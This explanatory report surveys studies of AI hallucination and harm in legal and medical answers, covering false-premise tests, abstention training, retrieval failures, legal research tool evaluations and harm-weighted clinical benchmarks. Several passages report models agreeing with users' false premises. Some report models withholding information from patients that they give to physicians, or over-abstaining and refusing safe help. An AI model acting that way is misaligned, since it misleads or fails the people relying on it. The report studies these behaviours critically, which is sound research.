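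Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, used a simpler design with 300 patient scenarios, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that six models accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 50 to 83 percent of cases. The researchers then added a line to the prompt reminding the models that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*. The average rate fell from 66 to 44 percent, and GPT-4o's from 53 to 23 percent. Making the models' choice of words less random had almost no effect on the rate.

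A clinic could easily add the warning to every prompt, but even with it, the average model still accepted more than two in five false details. The warning might also make a model treat true but unusual details as doubtful, which these figures do not measure. The scoring was lenient in one respect, because a reply that never mentioned the false detail counted as free of hallucination. A doctor reading that reply would not learn that the patient's record contained an error.

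A false statement can also come from an official-looking document. In February 2026, Eyal Klang, a senior researcher on both projects, said in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that a fabricated recommendation in a discharge note "can be repeated as if it were standard care."

The models in these two tests date from 2025 or earlier. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on orthodontics, including a slightly newer one, Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 100 questions, 45 contained something invented, such as a brand of brackets that doesn't exist. A program that searched for 36 kinds of hedging language found none in 175 of the 225 answers to those questions. Claude hedged in 42 percent of its answers and Llama 3.3 in 9 percent.

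Errors that could change a patient's treatment appeared in 27 percent of answers to questions with an invented element, compared with 2 percent of other answers. The coding rules exaggerate the difference, because they could count a fabricated treatment protocol only when the question contained an invention. A fairer comparison is between inventions that were a detail in a realistic clinical question, where the rate was 25 percent, and inventions that were the subject of the question, where it was 29 percent. Making the false premise more prominent evidently did not make it easier for the models to reject.

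### Training a model to abstain

Developers can reward a model for admitting ignorance. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on questions from medical entrance examinations, with four options and a fifth for "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 1 point, and an abstention earned r points. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering pays when

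p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r) / 2

The researchers varied r. For Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the results were:

| r | Answering pays above | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

The first row makes sense because a random guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so the model never gains by abstaining. In the last row, 82 percent of the answers the model still gave were right.

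Before training, and without the option to abstain, the model got 67.5 percent right and 32.5 percent wrong. Training with the strongest reward removed 22 wrong answers and 20 right ones per hundred questions. Offering the option without training, with an instruction to answer only if certain, removed about 5 wrong answers and 2 right ones. This removed more wrong answers for each right one lost, but far fewer wrong answers overall. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

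When the reward for saying "I don't know" is too high, a model stops answering questions. IBM's Granite, with 2 billion parameters, abstained on 78 percent of the questions at r = 0 and on all of them at r = 0.3. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know", so the same kind of training had no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first training it on examples in which they replaced 30 percent of the answers with "I don't know". Its wrong answers then fell from 50 to 26 percent, and its right answers from 50 to 35 percent.

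Demir found a similar trade-off when training a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to choose case holdings. The model trained on the correct answers scored 74.9 percent overall and picked a holding in 38 percent of the items that had no correct one. The model trained to copy Jev's probabilities picked a holding in only 31 percent of those items, but it scored 63.8 percent overall because it also abstained on many items that it could have answered. Gemini 4 Argon's results on AA-Omniscience suggest that larger models can also be trained to answer more cautiously, though Argon leaves many questions unanswered.

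### A flagged guess or silence

Professionals may well prefer a guess with a warning to no answer at all. They know how to check a rule, and a guess tells them where to start. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding a section of a statute from scratch takes 10 minutes and checking a suggested section takes 1. If the model's guesses are right half the time, a lawyer who checks every one spends an average of

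1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 minutes

and saves 4 minutes compared with a model that abstains. Even a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right would save a little time.

The calculation changes if the lawyer sometimes skips the check. Suppose that relying on a wrong section costs 1,000 minutes, or about two working days, in corrections and apologies to the court. If u is the share of guesses that the lawyer uses unchecked, the average cost of a guess is

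u × 0.5 × 1,000 + (1 − u) × 6

This exceeds the 10 minutes of an ordinary search once u is above about 0.8 percent, so skipping one check in 120 would cancel the benefit. Demir knows of no measurement of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary lookup, and argues that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should decide how cautious the tool is.

The warning also has to appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong. A model whose stated confidence in its fabricated citations was 91 percent would have left nearly all of them unflagged. If a model flags everything, readers can't use the flags to decide what to check first.

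Refusing to answer can also harm people, particularly those without a lawyer. In another example from *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heat asks for help without naming a city or state. Any single deadline for the repair would be wrong in many places. A refusal avoids that mistake but withholds advice that would be safe anywhere, which might include reporting the problem in writing and keeping a copy. A model can give that advice, ask where the tenant lives, and explain that the deadline depends on the local housing code.

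## Answering from retrieved sources instead of memory

A model that can search the web can look up the tenant's repair deadline in the local housing code instead of guessing or declining to answer. Searching prevents many errors but introduces others, because the system may find the wrong document or cite the right one for something it does not contain. In 2024, the two dominant American legal publishers sold research tools that searched legal databases before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025) found a false statement or a citation that did not support its claim in 17 to 33 percent of the tools' responses.

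### From question to citation

Suppose a planner in McMinnville, Oregon, asks a chatbot how wide a side yard a 41-foot building needs in the city's R-5 zone. The right answer is 9 feet, which is the 6-foot minimum plus one foot for every two feet of height above 35 feet.

To get there by retrieval, the system has to complete six steps, and each can fail in its own way:

| Step | What should happen | A possible failure | Resulting answer |
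|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The system searches for McMinnville, R-5, side yard and height | It leaves out the city | 5 feet, from Portland or North Bend |
| Search | It finds McMinnville's current zoning code | The database has only an old copy | Whatever the old code required |
| Selection | It gives the model the minimum and the height rule | It leaves out the height rule | 6 feet |
| Reading | The model applies both rules | It adds a foot for every foot above 35 | 12 feet |
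| Answer | The model adds 3 feet to 6 | It makes an arithmetic mistake | 10 feet, for example |
| Citation | It links to the height rule | It links to a page with only the minimum | 9 feet, with a source that gives 6 |

Rules are harder to search for than most facts. As Magesh and colleagues explain, most retrieval systems look for text that resembles the question, but a legal text can closely resemble the question and still come from the wrong jurisdiction or year. A database can also lack the rules altogether, like the collection of textbooks and old exam questions used for the Chinese planning examination.

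Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may also ignore the right passage when that passage contains a special rule that conflicts with a broader one found far more often in the training text. McMinnville's height rule could be an example, since most writing about side yards concerns ordinary houses.

Small failure rates add up over six steps. If each step succeeded 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, the share of answers with no failure would be

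0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83

and about one answer in six would have something wrong with it. Real steps are not independent. A bad query can spoil everything after it, while a model that notices it has another city's code can search again.

### What finding the right page is worth

A simple formula separates the effect of the search from the effect of the model. Let s be the probability that the right text reaches the model. If a failed search leaves the model no worse off than before, then

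Accuracy = s × accuracy with the right text + (1 − s) × accuracy from memory

In the test of Chinese building codes, models answered 45.3 percent of the table questions correctly from memory and 98.9 percent when they had the table rewritten as plain sentences. With a search that found the right table 80 percent of the time, accuracy would be about 88 percent. When software had converted the tables from images, accuracy was 72.7 percent even with the right table in the prompt, and would be only 67 percent with the same search. The bad conversion would lower accuracy by 21 points and the missed searches by 11. A planning office that scans its old codes would probably gain more from better scans than from a better search engine.

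The formula also works in reverse. In the German test of recently amended laws, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome for 40 percent of the questions from memory, 47 percent with web search and 83 percent with statutes filtered by date. Solving for s gives

s = (47 − 40) / (83 − 40) ≈ 16%

The same calculation gives 62 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Those estimates are close to the share of answers that used the right version of the law after a web search, which was 17 percent for ChatGPT-5.1 and 56 percent for Claude. Both models could apply the new law fairly well when they had it, so most of the difference between them came from how often their web searches found it.

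Filtering by place could help with zoning, as filtering by date helped with German law. If a system searched only McMinnville's code, it could not return North Bend's rule, however similar the wording.

The formula understates the harm from failed searches, because a wrong passage can mislead a model that would have answered correctly from memory. Magesh and colleagues cite experiments in which models answered worse when given text that only looked relevant.

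### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, marketed their tools as a solution to hallucination without having published a test. A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations".

Magesh and colleagues wrote or adapted 162 legal questions and took another 40 from existing sets. They registered all 202 publicly before testing so that they could not drop questions the tools answered well. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned differences between courts or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 had a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the researchers pasted each question into three products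 and read the answers themselves.

They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, and as incomplete if the tool refused or gave no sources for its claims. A false statement or a misgrounded citation made it a hallucination. The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers, since a lawyer can't be misled by a refusal:

| Product | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated, of complete answers (%) |
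|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19 | 62 | 17 to 19 | 47 to 50 |

(The ranges for Ask Practical Law AI reflect rounding in the published figures.)

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have similar hallucination rates in the fourth column, but only about half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were sound. That tool, another Thomson Reuters product, searched only articles by the company's own lawyers instead of cases and statutes, which explains why it so often had no answer. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for mistakes.

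All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 answering from memory. But the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4 on the questions they answered. The comparison may favor the tools, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

Each product displays the documents it retrieved, so the researchers could often see where an answer had gone wrong. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. Some hallucinations had more than one cause.

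| Cause | Lexis+ AI (%) | Westlaw (%) | Ask Practical Law AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| The source did not apply | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| The model agreed with a user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Most of Lexis+ AI's failures happened during the search for sources, and most of Westlaw's happened after it. For a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI retrieved a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated idea with a similar name. For a question about dismissing a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved articles on dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases. The tool needed to identify the question as one about negligence before searching, so writing a good query takes some legal reasoning.

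Reading errors could reverse the meaning of a source. One answer from Westlaw's tool said that the Supreme Court had established a rule about loan collateral in *Robers v. United States*, which held the opposite. Another of its answers said that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the United States Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

The tools handled questions with false premises better than the models without retrieval in the previous section. The tools were most accurate on these questions, and Lexis+ AI in particular often corrected the user. A question that assumes a nonexistent rule is easier to reject when the tool has retrieved the real one. But the tools still made some errors. Ask Practical Law AI, for example, wrongly agreed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the same-sex marriage decision and added more false details about the case.

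The publishers' claims and these results conflict partly because they rest on different definitions of hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases and statutes. LexisNexis' links led to real documents, so its citations were free of hallucination in that narrow sense. But as Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would be too. The broader definition is more useful to a lawyer.

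The rates don't measure how often the tools misled lawyers in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, and only the publishers know what their customers ask. The products also changed during the study and may have improved in the more than two years since.

### Web search in long answers

Most chatbot users can search only the open web, not a publisher's database. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general models use the open web. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. After each answer, another model wrote a follow-up question, until the conversation had three turns. The models were told to cite a source for each factual claim.

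To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each subject except programming, where they used all 200. Software took up to five claims from each answer, looked for the cited sources and read them, including PDFs. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source did not exist as described or did not support it. For programming, the software instead checked each whole response for invented packages and functions.

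| Hallucination rate (%) | Law | Medical guidelines | Research papers | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, from memory | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

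Claude with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate of the 17 setups tested. Search halved Claude's average rate, but almost all of the improvement came from medicine and research papers. On legal questions, Claude's rate fell by about a quarter with search, while GPT-5.2's rose slightly.

The kind of question may explain this. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' set or from bar exams. One asks whether a witness may testify that, the night before the alleged crime, the defendant said he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. American law students all learn the rule for that, so a model probably doesn't need to search for it, and the difficulty is in applying it. When GPT-5.2 answered legal questions from memory, reasoning lowered its hallucination rate from 46.4 percent to 33.5 percent.

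The medical questions came from specific guidelines, including those of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England. A model can correctly explain how a class of cancer drugs works and still be unable to identify which guideline contains which statement. Retrieval seems to help most with such details, which models recall poorly.

The medical rate of 29 percent includes true statements linked to pages that never mention them, so it isn't the share of advice that was wrong. A wrong claim can also count as supported if it faithfully repeats an outdated guideline. In the Google study of BMJ Best Practice, which measured the advice itself, web search raised adherence to the guidance by less than 5 points, although that study used other models and questions. Search may therefore improve a model's citations more than its recommendations.

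In the subjects that required sources, hallucination rates rose from turn to turn, and 3 to 20 percent of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The model's context includes its own earlier answers, so it can copy a bad citation from them. A doctor who spots one would probably do better to start a new conversation than to continue the same one.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

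Fan and colleagues also wanted to know whether models fabricate more about things that don't exist or about real things that few people have written about. They wrote 350 short questions on five subjects. In art and research, some questions were about invented artworks and papers, while others used the same wording for works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

Models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented and more likely to hallucinate when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest this is because an invented paper does not appear in the training text, whereas an obscure one appears just enough for the model to recognize it and guess. This fits the idea that recognizing a name can switch off a model's default refusal. North Bend's rear setback is a real but obscure fact, so a model might invent a distance for it but abstain when asked about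 a town that does not exist.

The finding seems to contradict the medical tests in which models accepted invented diseases and blood tests. Format may account for some of the difference. The medical models wrote full replies about a patient, and Fan and colleagues note that models abstain far more often when answering short questions than when writing long answers. A model may be able to recognize an unknown item when asked only about that item, but still fail to flag it in a long consultation.

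### How far to trust the automated judge

The judgments behind HalluHard's rates were all automated, with GPT-5-mini deciding whether a source supported a claim. Two postgraduate students checked the automated judge by labeling about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97 percent of the references but only 87.9 percent of the questions about content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5 percent of the content questions, so some were hard for people too.

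If the judge made mistakes at the same rate on supported and unsupported claims, a measured rate m would correspond to a true rate of

(m − e) / (1 − 2e)

where e is the judge's error rate. With m at 30 percent and e at 12.1 percent, the true rate would be about 24 percent. Different mistakes could push it the other way. The judge also worked from roughly 1,500 words of the retrieved text, and the passage that supports a claim may lie elsewhere in a long guideline. Small differences between models mean little, but errors of this size can't explain a fall from 86 to 29 percent.

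The test doesn't include Gemini with web search, because the judge could not open the links that Gemini's search returned. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

### Real sources and false statements

Web search is very good at removing invented sources. It is less good at making sure that the real ones support the answer. Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for research papers, and subtracting one from the total shows how many bad claims come with a real source:

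| Per 100 claims about research papers | Source missing or misdescribed | Source real but claim unsupported | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, from memory | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

For GPT-5.2, search removed about 22 errors that a reader could have found by looking up the source, but only one that the reader would have had to read the source to find. For Claude, search removed errors of both kinds, but three-quarters of the remaining errors cited a real source. A reader who only checks that a few links work will therefore miss most of the remaining errors.

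The difference between the models may come partly from the sources they cited. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from a search result. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, whose text is easier to reach. Relying on encyclopedic sources lowers the hallucination rate, but an encyclopedia article on zoning has no legal force. Many cities also publish their codes as PDFs, so a model may cite a code after reading only a search engine's summary of it.

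Readers who discover that a cited case is invented have reason to distrust the rest of the answer, whereas a working link encourages them to trust it. When researchers queried Lexis+ AI in 2024, it answered that a Missouri law makes unauthorized camping on state land a crime, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The case is real and describes the camping law, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that same case. A lawyer who opened the case would learn this only by reading on to the decision.

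An answer may be wrong even when it cites a valid case. Another answer from Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned. But *Reynolds* took the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. To catch this error, a lawyer has to check the cases that the cited case relies on.

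A well-cited answer can still contain claims with no citation. Westlaw's tool once stated a legal rule correctly, with a source, and then added an exception without one. The wording of the exception appeared only in the search results below the answer, in a Missouri case that a higher court had overruled on that point. Magesh and colleagues consider this pattern dangerous because it hides the source of the claims most likely to be false. A reader who has checked the citations and found them good may not notice that one claim has none.

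The hardest errors to catch are omissions, because even a careful check of a citation shows only that a statement has support, not that the system found every rule that applies. If the chatbot tells the planner in McMinnville that the side yard is 6 feet and links to the city's code, the cited passage will support that figure. The correct figure is 9 feet, because a different passage has a separate rule for tall buildings.

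### Newer legal research tools against lawyers

A later test of legal research tools, *VLAIR* (2025) by the evaluation company Vals AI, had more encouraging results. Large American law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, supplied 200 questions with model answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT with web search and to three specialized tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Practicing lawyers answered the same questions and could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

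The AI products scored 74 to 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80 percent and the specialized tools scored 78 to 81 percent. LawSites reported the comparison with lawyers in *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

An accuracy score of 80 percent does not mean that four answers in five were right. Graders gave each answer up to three points, with two for an answer that reached the right conclusion but had minor errors or omissions. A tool would score 80 percent if 80 answers were perfect and 20 completely wrong, or if 40 were perfect and 60 had small flaws:

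(40 × 3 + 60 × 2) / (100 × 3) = 80%

A law firm would much prefer the second tool. The lawyers also lost points for short answers that left out parts of the reference answer, and they received fewer zeros than the AI products.

The specialized tools' main advantage was their citations, which scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT's on average. ChatGPT did better only on questions that depended on very recent information, because it searched the live web. When it could not find a particular judgment or law, it sometimes reported this but still answered from memory.

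Several of the failures occurred before the search. One question was about remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognized the securities terms and scored 100 percent. Some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question and looked up the wrong law. Vals AI also made the query step easier than it would be in most practice by adding a line to each question that named the jurisdiction to search.

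Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not fall. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer was three, which was correct as of March 2025, but Colorado's law expired on July 1, just before Vals AI collected the responses. ChatGPT found the two states whose laws were still in force but cited only an article. None of the specialized tools mentioned Colorado, and the lawyers scored 55 percent.

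The results can't show whether LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have fixed their problems from 2024, because neither took part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors had to agree to be tested and could withdraw before publication, so a company that expected a poor score could easily opt out. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

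### Complete legal documents

Legal research is often only the first stage of a longer job. In May 2026 Harvey, a legal AI company, released the Legal Agent Benchmark, in which an AI agent receives a folder of documents and must produce finished work, such as a report on which of a company's contracts would be affected by its sale. The right text is already in the folder, so the benchmark mainly tests how well the agent selects and reads it. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open-Source Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026) reports that the rubric for one task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion, on the reasoning that one missed risk can ruin a deal.

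*Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) concluded that leading models were far from mastering legal work under that standard. Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the benchmark with 120 unpublished tasks and reported the results that July in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 93.6 percent of all the criteria but completing only 17 tasks (14.2 percent). Thirteen of the 28 models completed none.

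The two percentages are compatible because a long list of criteria leaves many chances to fail. A model that met each of 57 criteria with a probability of 93.6 percent, independently, would meet all of them only

0.936⁵⁷ ≈ 2%

of the time. Fable 5 did better than that, presumably because some tasks have shorter lists and because its failures clustered in the harder ones.

A list of required points is good at catching omissions but can miss invented content. A report that covered all nine issues and invented a tenth could have passed the July version if no criterion mentioned the invention. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, closes that gap by checking reports against the source documents, and it uses three judges per report instead of one. Artificial Analysis made the change with Harvey, whose studies had found that hallucinations strongly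 influence which documents lawyers prefer. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, and Vals AI runs a third version of the benchmark with different tasks and tools.

All-or-nothing grading may be too harsh for a first draft, since a lawyer who knows what is missing can add it and still save hours. But at Fable 5's average rate, a report with 57 criteria would fail three or four of them, and the lawyer might have to go back through the whole folder to find out which.

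## Factual errors and harmful errors in medicine

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot how to start a patient on the diabetes drug metformin. The patient's kidney filtration rate is 25, and the American label rules the drug out below 30. One answer includes a warning about the kidneys but gives the wrong year for the drug's approval, which is harmless. A second wrongly gives 20 as the lowest safe rate. A doctor who believed it could prescribe the drug, which could build up and make the patient's blood dangerously acidic. A third contains nothing false. It explains how metformin lowers blood sugar and suggests a sensible dose but doesn't mention the kidneys, so the patient could become just as ill.

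The first two answers each contain a factual error and the last contains none, but only the first is safe to follow. Medical researchers have begun to grade answers by what could happen to the patient. Most of the severe errors they find are actions the answer left out.

### What an examination leaves out

Multiple-choice medical exams rarely show whether a model would omit a necessary step, such as checking kidney function, because the step is listed among the options. A wrong answer also loses one mark whether it would give the patient a rash or kill them. And examiners usually edit a case to include every detail needed to answer the question, whereas real patients seldom provide all of those details.

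*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 models' scores for avoiding harm with their scores on other tests. Scores for avoiding harm had no significant correlation with scores on MedQA, a standard set of medical examination questions. This may be partly because leading models all score near the top on medical examinations, so their scores differ little. The best predictor was LMArena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. Its correlation of 0.64 accounts for about 41 percent of the variation (0.64²).

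### Grading answers by harm

Wu and colleagues chose 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from a set of 16,399 written questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about real patients. Eight language models proposed suitable and unsuitable actions for a doctor to take in each case, and the researchers merged the proposals into 4,249 actions. Three physicians, in most cases specialists, rated each action on a nine-point scale that covers both the harm an unsuitable action could do and the harm of leaving out a needed one. For a simple urinary infection, the needed actions include a urine test, a standard antibiotic, and advice on when to come back. An error counts as severe only if all three raters judged it severe.

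The strict rule for severe errors probably makes the counts conservative. Using models to propose the actions could also make them conservative, since a step that all eight models overlooked might not be on the list.

The first version of the study tested models from 2025:

| | Severe errors per 100 cases | Cases with at least one severe error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | 12 to 15 | about 9 |
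| Worst models | 40 | 22 |
| Reassurance only, with no tests or treatment | 29 | 29 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that doing nothing was potentially more harmful than any of the models. A system that did nothing but reassure patients made severe errors in a larger share of cases than any model, but the worst models made a larger number of severe errors in total.

A mid-2026 revision adds newer models and ten altered versions of every case. Individual systems made severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. Systems that search medical references did better than general models, which gave their best answers when the prompt encouraged completeness. AMBOSS, a medical reference company, reports that its own search system, LiSA, had the highest overall score and the lowest rate of severe errors. Doximity's *Which AI gives the safest medical advice*,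 which promotes a competing product, lists GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 among the general models tested.

These percentages don't describe ordinary visits. The questions were ones that had puzzled a primary-care doctor enough to ask a specialist.

### Missing actions and wrong ones

In the first version of the study, omissions caused half of all harmful errors and about three-quarters of the severe ones:

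| Share of errors (%) | Missing action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful errors | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| Severe errors | 76.6 | 23.4 |
| Severe errors if a system picked actions at random | 63.9 | 36.1 |

The last row shows that the list of actions itself favors omissions, since a system with no medical knowledge would also have made most of its severe errors by leaving something out. The models' share of omissions exceeded chance, but only by about 13 points. In the revised version, omissions made up more than 80 percent of severe errors, with a larger share for weaker models than for stronger ones.

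The study grades only the actions that models recommend, which can be wrong even when the stated facts are right. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended canceling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction. Gemini graded the first reaction correctly and advised warning her that the next could be worse. Its main error was in judgment, so a fact check might have found little to correct.

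The share of harmful errors that begin with a false fact is unknown. It could be smaller than 23 percent, the share of severe errors that were wrong actions, because some of those actions came from bad judgment rather than a false fact. It could also be larger, because false facts can cause omissions too, such as leaving out a test that the model wrongly classed as unnecessary. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* is one of the few studies that tried to link hallucination and harm directly. It found a possible association, but its raters agreed so poorly on which statements were hallucinations that the link needs further study.

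Patients are more exposed to omissions than doctors, because a doctor may notice a missing step. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to test answers about breathing problems. A plausible but incomplete answer can harm a patient who then misses a warning sign or delays urgent care.

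Models sometimes omit medical information that they can recall. *IatroBench* (2026) scores six models on 60 scenarios, with separate scores for harmful advice and harmful omissions. The models gave less help to a patient than to a physician who presented the same facts, so they evidently had some of the missing information and withheld it. In nine scenarios about harm reduction, which means making a risky behavior less dangerous without insisting that it stop, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 on a scale of omission harm from 0 to 4, and it received a 4 in one of them. Claude Opus averaged 0.7.

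Caution can therefore make a model less safe. Wu and colleagues measured each model's restraint, meaning how far it kept to clearly appropriate actions and avoided doubtful ones, and found that safety was highest at a moderate level. Prompting GPT-5, a rather restrained model, to recommend more actions raised its safety score, but doing the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended freely, lowered its score.

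The study's raters judged only medical harm to the patient, so the study leaves out the financial cost of recommending more care. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. Unnecessary tests can also lead to unnecessary treatment.

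### More false statements, less harm

The revised study gives a mild harm a weight of 1, a moderate harm 8 and a severe harm 24. With those weights,

Expected harm = mild errors + 8 × moderate errors + 24 × severe errors

Consider two systems with invented error counts:

| Per 100 cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless false statements | 22 | 4 |
| Mildly harmful false statements | 6 | 1 |
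| Moderately harmful false statements | 2 | 1 |
| Severely harmful omissions | 1 | 4 |
| All false statements | 30 | 6 |
| Expected harm | 46 | 105 |

The sum is 6 + 16 + 24 = 46 for System A and 1 + 8 + 96 = 105 for System B. System A makes five times as many false statements as System B but causes less than half the harm, so a buyer who compared them by hallucination rate would choose System B, the more dangerous system.

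The weights are a convention. Wu and colleagues chose these values because the ranking of models stayed stable when they varied them slightly, not because anyone had measured a severe harm to be 24 times as bad as a mild one. The exact figure hardly matters in this example, because System A comes out ahead whenever a severe error counts for more than about 4 mild ones, and the scale already gives a moderate error a weight of 8.

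False statements still matter. If each system made one severe omission, System A would cause 46 points of harm and System B would cause 33.

### Models against doctors on paper

The claim that models already make fewer errors than doctors rests mostly on written tests. The best known is HealthBench, released by OpenAI in 2025 and described in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI and 262 doctors from 60 countries created 5,000 medical conversations and some 48,000 scoring criteria. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60, nearly twice the 0.32 of GPT-4o from August 2024. In the first comparison, in September 2024, doctors who edited a model's answer improved it, and doctors who wrote their own without help scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers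 from o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the doctors' answers.

OpenAI points out that this comparison is limited because the test rewards long written messages, which doctors rarely send to patients. The test gives points for accuracy, completeness, communication and following instructions, so an overall score of 0.60 doesn't measure the share of correct answers or the amount of harm.

HealthBench Professional, a harder successor, tests models on clinicians' work. About a third of its examples come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in models, and the hardest conversations are over-represented. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without it. Doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8.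 The selection of hard conversations should, if anything, have put the models at a disadvantage. However, OpenAI designed the test, and its own product scored highest by a wide margin.

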